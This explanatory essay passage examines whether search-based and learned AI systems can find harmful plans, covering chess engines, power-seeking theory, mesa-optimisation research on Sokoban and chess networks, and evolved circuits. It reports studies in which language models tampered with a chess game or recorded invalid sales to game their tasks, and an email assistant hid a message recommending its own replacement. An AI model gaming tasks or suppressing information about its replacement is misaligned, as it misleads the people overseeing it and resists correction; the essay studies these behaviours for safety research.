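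The Singapore group matches a line of research to each property. Developers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment, or "sandbox". They can limit generality with "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in dangerous subjects. They can limit intelligence by using a system no more capable than the job requires. The group admits that these methods are not always reliable or competitive. Even the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods tend to fail after several hundred steps of retraining. The point about competitiveness resembles Gwern's economic argument, since a limit that makes a product worse gives somebody a reason to remove it.

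The scheme is mainly about losing control of a single system, and it offers little help with a city's traffic problems. A route planner is low on two of the three properties, but thousands of phones running one can still congest a road by sending drivers down it.

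## Chess engines, which search very well inside a closed world

Chess is a harder test of the inability argument than route planning. No engine can search an ordinary game to its end, so faster machines and better programs keep improving play. Bostrom worried about powerful search, and few everyday programs search as powerfully as a chess engine.

### How an engine picks a move

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. Like most engines, it starts by listing the legal moves. White has 20 in the starting position and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 possible sequences of two single moves, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four.

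These sequences form a tree. The engine can't follow every branch to checkmate, so it stops at some depth and scores the position there, for example +1 if White is about a pawn ahead. It then works backwards, keeping the highest score at White's turns and the lowest at Black's, because it assumes Black will choose whatever is worst for White.

An engine can skip much of the tree by using a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose it is playing White and has worked out that move A scores +0.3 against the best defense. It then looks at move B, and the first reply it tries wins a knight for Black, for a score of −3. B is already worse than A, and Black's other replies could only lower its score, so the engine can drop B without checking them. A tutorial on Lichess, a free chess site, gives the general rule that a position doesn't need to be evaluated if its value can't change the result.

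Alpha–beta pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a chess engine has to check. With 35 legal moves in each position, a search ten single moves deep has $35^{10}$ end positions, or about $2.8\times10^{15}$. The Stockfish team reports speeds of over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At 500 million, checking every end position would take 64 days. If the engine always tries the best move first, pruning gives the same answer after checking only about $2\times35^5$ end positions, roughly 105 million, which takes a fifth of a second.

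A chess engine can't identify the best move in advance, but it can guess well. Stockfish's *General terms*, a glossary for users, describes the main techniques. The engine searches to a small depth, then repeatedly searches deeper, using the earlier passes to choose which moves to try first. It also takes riskier shortcuts, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, which can make it miss a good move. It doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange. If it stopped just after its queen captured a pawn, it would count the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move.

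A small neural network scores the positions. Until 2020, Stockfish used handwritten rules that gave points for things like extra pieces, a safe king and mobility. The developers say the switch to a network added hundreds of points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. When time runs out, the engine outputs the first move of the best line it has found.

### How strong engines are

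The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, or a score of about 56% against it. In the 2026 final of the main engine championship, a development version of Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

One widely used list put Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2840 in May, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). A gap of 810 points would mean that Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, but this is only a rough guide because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Ratings also differ between engine lists. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics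 (5th September 2026)*, puts Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one chess variant and 3829 for another, with Reckless slightly ahead of it on the first list. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratings, since the developers say that Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

### Why better search adds no new kinds of plan

Stockfish searches only among legal chess moves. A move consists of a starting square, a destination square and, when a pawn reaches the last rank, a choice of new piece. Stockfish can't represent "copy this program to another machine" or "stop the user from closing the window", so it can't compare such a plan with castling. A faster processor lets it look further ahead in the same game.

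Bostrom suggested that a capable enough search might try to acquire more computers. Chess engines are a good test of this, because more hardware would help them. According to the Stockfish glossary, more processor threads and more memory usually improve play. But the user sets both amounts, and no branch of the search tree can include getting a second computer.

For a chess engine, as for a calculator, pernicious policies exist only in a trivial sense. Forty moves with thirty options each could encode about $10^{59}$ messages, and some might persuade an opponent to do something foolish. But the engine scores moves only by its chances in the game, and moves chosen to spell out a message would usually lose.

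Outsiders can check most of this because the code is public. Programmers routinely test a move generator by counting the sequences it produces and comparing the totals with known figures, such as the 197,281 above. The neural network is much harder to read, but it returns only a score, so if it has learned something strange, the engine plays a bad move.

Armstrong warned that developers can end up testing policies that a system can't test itself, so the way chess engines are developed also matters. Stockfish's volunteers accept or reject a change to the code based on tens of thousands of games against an older version, and they had run more than 10.3 billion games by November 2026. In principle, a change that won by slowing down the other program on the same computer could pass. But people write the changes and other people can read them, so a person would probably have to come up with a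 trick like that. Evolutionary search has less of this protection, because the computer generates the changes and a flawed score can reward the wrong ones.

Chess engines can still cause other harms. People misuse them to cheat in games against other people, and bugs once made Stockfish run out of time and lose championship games. Neither harm involves a search for anything outside chess.

### Omohundro's chess robot

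One of the best-known arguments about dangerous AI starts from a chess-playing robot. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that the robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care, because it would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources.

Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this. The conclusion follows from his assumptions about the robot.

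He explained those assumptions in a 2008 presentation of the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He used "intelligent system" to mean one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. His robot can predict and reason about the effects of its actions, and it can change its own software and hardware. It also values the chess it will play in future, so being off counts as a loss.

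Stockfish's only action is to output a move, and it predicts only positions on a board. It doesn't rewrite its own code. Its score covers only the current game, not future ones. Omohundro's robot gives shutdown a very low score, but Stockfish doesn't score it because shutdown is not a chess position. When version 19 receives an invalid position or command, it prints an error message and ends its own process. Attaching a mechanical arm to move the pieces wouldn't change any of this.

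*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes a stronger form of the same objection. It argues that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so a chess program can't step outside chess however much computing power it gets. On this view, designers who widen the space have built a different machine, and it would be unsurprising if an armed military drone that had been taught chess shot its opponent.

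The argument that narrow AI tools are safe because they cannot find or test harmful plans holds for chess engines, but it is less reassuring about other tools. A limited search space protects people only when designers know where it ends. That is easy to know when the space is a list of legal moves, and much harder when the output can be any text or computer command.

Omohundro was also talking about "sufficiently powerful" systems that learn and improve themselves, so Stockfish doesn't refute his whole argument, only the idea that skill alone produces these drives. Engines have gained hundreds of rating points since 2008 and are no closer to resisting shutdown. Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine whose network has learned some look-ahead, also outputs only chess moves.

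### When a system tends to seek power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a precise condition under which something like Omohundro's conclusion follows. Let $\theta$ be the setting that directs a system, such as its reward function. Let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the system brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The system is retargetable from a set $A$ to a set $B$ if there is one fixed rearrangement $\phi$ of the setting, such as swapping the rewards for two outcomes, for which

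$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

for every $\theta$. In plain words, whenever the system goes for $A$, someone could make it go for $B$ by rearranging its rewards in that way.

Their main theorem is a counting argument. Suppose every setting that favors $A$ has $n$ such rearrangements that favor $B$, and no two of these produce the same setting. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many favor $B$ as favor $A$.

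Turner and Tadepalli's first example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Two make death the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits best. Twice as many assignments therefore favor staying alive, because survival leaves more outcomes open. This is what they mean by seeking power, and the result doesn't require a system that maximizes its reward perfectly.

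The theorem requires a system that can reach the options. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. It stays there whatever values a designer gives the items, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

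Another method can explore three more rooms. The first room has a key and the others have a sword. If the method stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword, so this method is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable in general, because people want algorithms they can use for many different tasks.

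Stockfish and DQN both fall outside the theorem, but for different reasons. DQN's limit is temporary, because the other rooms exist in its game and a better explorer would find them. A chess engine's search tree contains only chess positions, so searching deeper would never reach an outcome like the engine still running tomorrow. An engine is quite retargetable within the game, but not outside it. Changing the values of the pieces makes it head for different positions. The old handwritten rules also gave points for mobility, which is a kind of power, but only on the board.

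An engine's scoring can affect whether its owner keeps it running, because people delete engines that play badly. But almost any random rearrangement of a good scoring function would make the engine play terribly, so most rearrangements would lead to deletion, which is the opposite of the tendency in the theorem.

The theorem counts possible settings but does not predict which one a developer will choose, so a retargetable system with a carefully chosen goal may be harmless. Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. They add that the results are less worrying for a system that someone can retarget only between immediate actions, not between final outcomes. A system that the theorem does not cover may still be unsafe, because retargetability is only a sufficient condition for the tendency. Such a system could seek power under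 the particular setting it has, or do harm in some other way.

### Giving the game to a language model

Unlike a chess engine, which is safe because it can consider only chess moves, a language model can describe almost any plan, including plans about files and programs. In 2025, Palisade Research asked language models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that some of the models altered the game instead of outplaying the engine. This is specification gaming, which means scoring high by exploiting a gap between the written objective and the result people wanted.

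The experiment is good evidence that the behavior can happen, but weaker evidence of how common it is. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the experiment as a single toy setting.

A related experiment with a simpler game separates some of the causes. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a game of tic-tac-toe to three reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model had to move in a position where the opponent threatened to complete either of two diagonals. It could block only one, so it could not win by fair play. The description also covered the program running the game and the commands available, though no such program existed. Malmqvist varied the instruction that came before the description and recorded only what each model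 said it would do. The table shows how often each model proposed tampering with the game.

| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Will do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Is evil and aims to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always finds a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

The last row averages about 75%, although the paper's summary gives 77.3%. In the third row, which looks harmless, models told never to consider a losing move ended the session in 51% to 66% of cases. They proposed to stop playing so that they would not lose, unlike Omohundro's robot, which stays on so that it can play.

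Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings outside games, including customer service, sales records, data entry and programming, each with an opportunity to score well in a way nobody wanted. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that the user replace the assistant, which is fairly close to Omohundro's prediction. The researchers compared how often it hid that message with how often it hid a similar one about replacing a different product.

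Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Average rates were highest in the easy programming problems, the sales task, and a multiple-choice test that showed the model which wrong answer would earn the most points. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

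The researchers also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. Averaged across the pairs, the increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

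Letting a finished model reason more had a smaller effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all, so their gaming did not simply rise with effort.

### Goal, knowledge or access

Replacing Stockfish with a language model changes at least three things. The goal becomes an English instruction such as "win", which doesn't include the rules unless somebody adds them. The system has knowledge of computers as well as chess, and it can issue commands.

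Of these, access explains less than it seems to, because access matters only once a system can represent what the access allows. Stockfish usually runs as an ordinary program on someone's computer, and the operating system may well let it change the user's files. But Stockfish has no step that could turn its search result into such a change. Connecting its output to a command line would only send chess moves there.

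A model also does not need special access to game a task. In the multiple-choice test, it can only pick an answer. It games the test by picking the wrong answer that earns points, which requires information about how the test is scored. Without access to the computer, a model could not have altered Palisade's chess game, but it might still have gamed some other task.

The evidence on goals is clearer. In Malmqvist's experiment, the models' knowledge and described access stayed the same, and changing only the wording raised R1's rate from 0% to 81%. Instructions can also lower the rate. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the available exploit, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less in programming. They caution that people in real deployments rarely know every exploit to forbid. Permission to fail also helped in some cases. When the data-entry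 instructions allowed models to skip an impossible task, the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%.

The effect of knowledge is the hardest to isolate. The comparison of open models keeps the task and access fixed, but the additional training may have changed both what the models could do and what they were inclined to do. Some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the harder settings, so gaming was impossible for them. Their low rate of gaming, like DQN's failure to leave the first room, should not be counted as good behavior.

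Neither study changed only the model's access to the computer. A cleaner test would give the same model the same instruction to beat Stockfish, once with control of the computer and once through a program that accepts only legal moves. If that program were secure, the model could not tamper with the game, just as a chess engine cannot by design. The model's written reasoning might still show how often it looked for a way around the rules.

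## Networks that learned to plan without being built to

Anyone can read Stockfish's search in its source code, but a neural network is harder to inspect because programmers write only its layout and training procedure. Training then sets a million or more numbers that determine what the network computes. Research on two game-playing networks shows that a network can learn to plan even though nobody built a planner into it, so the lack of a hand-written search doesn't prove that a network can't find a harmful plan. Whether a network that plans is dangerous depends on what it can plan about.

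### Optimisers that nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described the general problem. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

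Training is also a search, through possible settings of the network's numbers, so Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. They call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The network's search may use a different objective from the one in training, because training selects networks only for how well they score.

The paper's example is a network that learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. During training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior only when the network is put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

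A system might therefore run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and it might search for the wrong thing. In 2019 this was mostly a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that produce such optimisers were "very poorly understood".

### A puzzle network with no planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area inside the walls.

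Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning. They gave it no rules, no simulator for trying out moves and no planning algorithm. The network receives the board and outputs one of four moves. During training, it received a large reward for finishing a level, a small reward for each box on a target and a small penalty for every step. Its architecture is fairly ordinary, except that it processes each board several times before moving. The best all-round version has three layers and runs through them three times per move.

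After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of the test levels. Three other networks, whose layouts imitate a planning algorithm, solved between 56% and 84%. A network's layout was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would solve a planning puzzle.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. In one test, they gave the trained network extra computing time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same board repeatedly. This raised its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reported a 4.7% gain from six extra steps.

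Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Circling gives the network more passes over the board before it makes a push it can't undo. When the researchers made it idle for six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. This is a small-scale version, using only legal moves, of Bostrom's worry that a capable search might acquire more computing power.

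Behavior alone can't show whether a network plans. Extra passes might also help a network that uses many rules of thumb and takes a while to settle on an answer. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell the difference.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They used probes to look for plans. Each probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. For every square, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off it, if ever, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it.

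The probes predicted these future moves far better from the activations than control probes did from the raw board. The controls are important because a powerful probe could compute a plan itself, and researchers would then wrongly attribute that plan to the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about probes that read board positions from a network that plays Othello. The main probes for Sokoban had only 160 adjustable numbers each and used the activations at a single square, so they could compute little themselves.

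The plans also became more accurate when the network had extra time, which fits a process that starts with a rough plan and improves it. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

However, a network can contain information it never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan and checked whether the behavior changed. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern of activations that their probe associated with "never goes here" along the short route, and the pattern for taking the long route at its start.

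After edits to the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when the choice was where to walk, and 80.6% of the time when it was where to push a box. Edits using patterns from untrained probes produced the long route only 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plans that the probes detect.

### How the network builds a route

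Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm. The network keeps its working state in 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. The paper identifies 59 of them as path channels, which store future moves. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others look further ahead, so the network can store two different pushes that start from the same square at different times.

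The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels extend a path forward from a box, one square at a time, and others extend one backward from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it. If the two paths meet, the box has a complete route.

Walls put negative numbers into the path channels. The same kernels carry those numbers back along the path, which erases the failed section and lets another branch grow. This is a form of backtracking. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

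An ablation test, in which researchers disable part of a network, supports this account. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing only a random 37 of them, and the rate still fell by 41.3%.

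The researchers then edited the channels to make the network choose a different move, which worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels. To test the backtracking, they changed the negative numbers to positive ones. In the long-term channels, this stopped the network from erasing the neighboring part of the path 85.1% of the time. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall.

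The researchers trained the network only on 10×10 levels, counting the walls, then tested it on much larger boards. Its final stage works only on 10×10 boards, so they used a small replacement. The network could then solve one 20×20 level but not the 40×40 version, because the numbers in the path channels faded as the path grew. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, the network solved the 40×40 level with no further training. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop on this level.) Someone who tested only the original network would have underestimated how far its algorithm could plan.

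The network's inner preference also differs slightly from its training reward. The mismatch resembles the red-door problem but is harmless. Every step reduces the reward, so the network should choose the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote most of each route into the network's memory, leaving two squares of each to fill in. The network chose the longer route. It seems to favor whichever route connects to the target first and most strongly, which is normally the shorter one because paths grow one square at a time.

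Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. That is a reasonable reading, but Hubinger's definition requires an explicit objective, and the network meets it only if the strength of a path counts as the path's score. The researchers reverse-engineered only part of the network, but they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately, so the result is not peculiar to one training run. Whether or not the label fits, the trained network has a planner that was not part of its design.

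### Look-ahead in a chess network

The complete Leela Chess Zero engine uses its neural network to guide a search that people wrote. Researchers removed the search and studied only the policy network, which takes one position and, in a single pass, assigns a probability to each legal move. Even without the search, the network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found the first evidence that this network looks ahead. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one doesn't. Each has a best line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

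Their main method was activation patching, which meant running the network on a puzzle but replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this in one of the middle layers for the square where the third move will land reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. That square should have no special importance if the network used only rules of thumb about the current position. Leaving aside the altered square and the one where the first move lands, patching the most important of the other squares would on average take 50% down only to about 37%.

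They also found a route that carries information about the third move to the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same type to zero would cut a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less. A probe could identify the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting a later square in one line often raised the odds of the other line, which suggests that the network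 considers both. Cruz concedes that these methods can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The case for a learned planning algorithm is therefore weaker in chess than in Sokoban, where researchers can identify the weights that build the plan.

### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same chess network sometimes finds the right move and then plays another. They applied the network's output stage to each of its 15 layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layer replaced it with another.

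Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten ones end in checkmate, and 87% require a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching gave a similar pattern of effects, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the solution was being overridden by a learned preference for moves that are safe in the chess sense, such as those that protect the king. That preference makes sense in most games.

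To test this, they used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a network's activations to change its behavior. Their pattern made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding it near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

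Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so a recovered puzzle doesn't by itself prove that the network already had the answer. The evidence that it did is the correct move in the middle layers and the look-ahead that supports it. The training objective didn't favor these mistakes either. If the forgotten positions had come up in training, the search that supplies the network's targets would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move.

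A capability can therefore be present without showing in behavior, which seriously weakens any inability argument based on tests. The reinforcement learning method that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge failed because it couldn't explore. Leela's network sometimes failed even though it contained the right answer. A tester sees only a failure in both cases, but in the second, a small change could make the ability appear. Sandmann and colleagues note that unfamiliar or adversarial inputs may also reveal hidden capabilities.

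### Why a hidden planner can still be harmless

Learned planning changes the answers to only some of Armstrong's four questions. It makes a network better at finding policies, and perhaps at testing them, but it doesn't expand the set of policies available to find. Like Stockfish, the Sokoban network and Leela work in a closed world. The Sokoban network's path channels store directions on squares, and Leela's output stage gives illegal moves a probability of zero. The Sokoban network gained extra computation by walking around a puzzle, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it represents the computer it runs on.

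The discovery is more worrying for systems with a wider range of inputs and outputs. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. A planner inside a language model could consider far more than moves in a game. Training a model only to predict the next word doesn't guarantee that it has no planner, which also matters for proposals to build a predictor without goals.

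Language models show some evidence of planning on a small scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for possible rhyme words became active before the model wrote the second line of a couplet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that, in the one model family tested, larger models plan more, but piecemeal, with no single mechanism that serves every task. Choosing a rhyme in advance is very far from forming a harmful plan.

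### Why researchers can't yet rule planning out

Probes, ablation and steering work well together when there is a plan to find. A probe suggests where the plan is, a control checks that the probe isn't computing the plan itself, and ablation or steering shows whether the plan affects behavior. Together, these methods leave little doubt that the Sokoban network forms plans and acts on them.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because researchers may have looked for the wrong thing. Bush and colleagues had good reason to expect square-by-square plans in Sokoban, since the game is played on a grid. Nobody has an equally good guess about how a general assistant might store a plan to mislead someone.

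Later work weakened one negative result in the Sokoban research. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. Their 2025 study examined the same network's weights directly and found competing routes, one of which suppresses the other. This is closer to search than the earlier result suggested.

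The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Leela's policy network has about 109 million, and large language models have many more. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation, and the researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Ablation shows only how much a network depends on the parts that researchers have identified, and another part that they haven't found could do the same job.

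Reading a language model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. In one position, the model wrote a sensible plan to force a win and chose the best move, but misstated which pieces were on the board. The written plan may not have produced the move. A model could also plan without writing anything down, as the Sokoban network does.

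Bush and colleagues do not settle whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Developers can't yet use these methods to certify that a large network does no internal search.

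## Evolved circuits and evolved programs

A planner inside a trained network is hard to see, but in evolutionary search, programmers write the whole procedure themselves. The traditional version doesn't plan or use any knowledge of the problem, yet it produces designs that nobody had imagined, including some that score well without doing the intended task. Bostrom cited evolved circuits as evidence that a powerful search can produce unexpected results. The best-known cases support this, though none of them did serious damage.

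### Vary, score, select

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and competition. A computer can meet all three. It keeps a population of candidates, each stored as a string of bits or a piece of code, and scores each one. It then copies the better ones more often than the worse ones, makes random changes to the copies, and scores again. Researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function, another name for an objective function.

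A route planner needs a map to predict how long a route will take, but an evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, which can be measured on a real device instead of calculated. The search needs no description of how the device works, and it doesn't represent why one candidate beat another. This is enough for a "yes" to Armstrong's third question, because the search tests policies by trying them in the world.

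However, the search can't look ahead. It usually reaches a complicated design only through a series of simpler ones that each score a little better than the last, so a design without such a path is very hard to find.

### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first use of evolution directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had presented the work at a conference in 1996. He used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, each computing a simple logical function of signals from its neighbors. A string of 1,800 bits set the cells' wiring and functions, allowing about $10^{542}$ different circuits.

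The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

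Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two strings together, and changed about three random bits in each.

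None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after about 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, which took two to three weeks.

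To learn which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values one by one and kept each change that did not hurt performance. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet performance dropped when he fixed them, severely in one case. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit relied on the continuous electrical behavior of the transistors in its logic gates rather than on the gates' logic. Digital designers normally take care to suppress that behavior.

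This made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings. The chip's temperature had stayed within five degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered to the wrong voltage a small part of the time.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. In his own paper, Thompson tested a smaller change by loading the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar trouble on a different chip, because no two chips have exactly the same delays.

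Thompson's circuit shows that a score reflects performance only under the conditions tested. It is not an example of specification gaming, because it did what Thompson wanted.

### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a clearer mismatch between the score and the goal. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in almost any pattern through programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator (a circuit that generates its own steady signal) that ran at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

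Transistors in random arrangements almost never oscillate, so preliminary runs made no progress. Layzell therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise. The computer took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second. Let $a$ be the average strength of the signal, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest readings, $f^\star$ the target and $k$ a constant. Above 60 Hz the score was

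$$a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f^\star-|f^\star-f|\bigr),$$

and at lower frequencies it was just $a$. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the bracket is largest when the frequency is on target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits were using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough over two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. The scoring formula has no term for where a signal comes from, so an amplified radio signal could score as well as one the circuit generated itself.

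These circuits were pernicious policies in Armstrong's sense, though harmless. Other circuits from the same laboratory had stranger dependencies. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current escaped through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

### What a simulation leaves out

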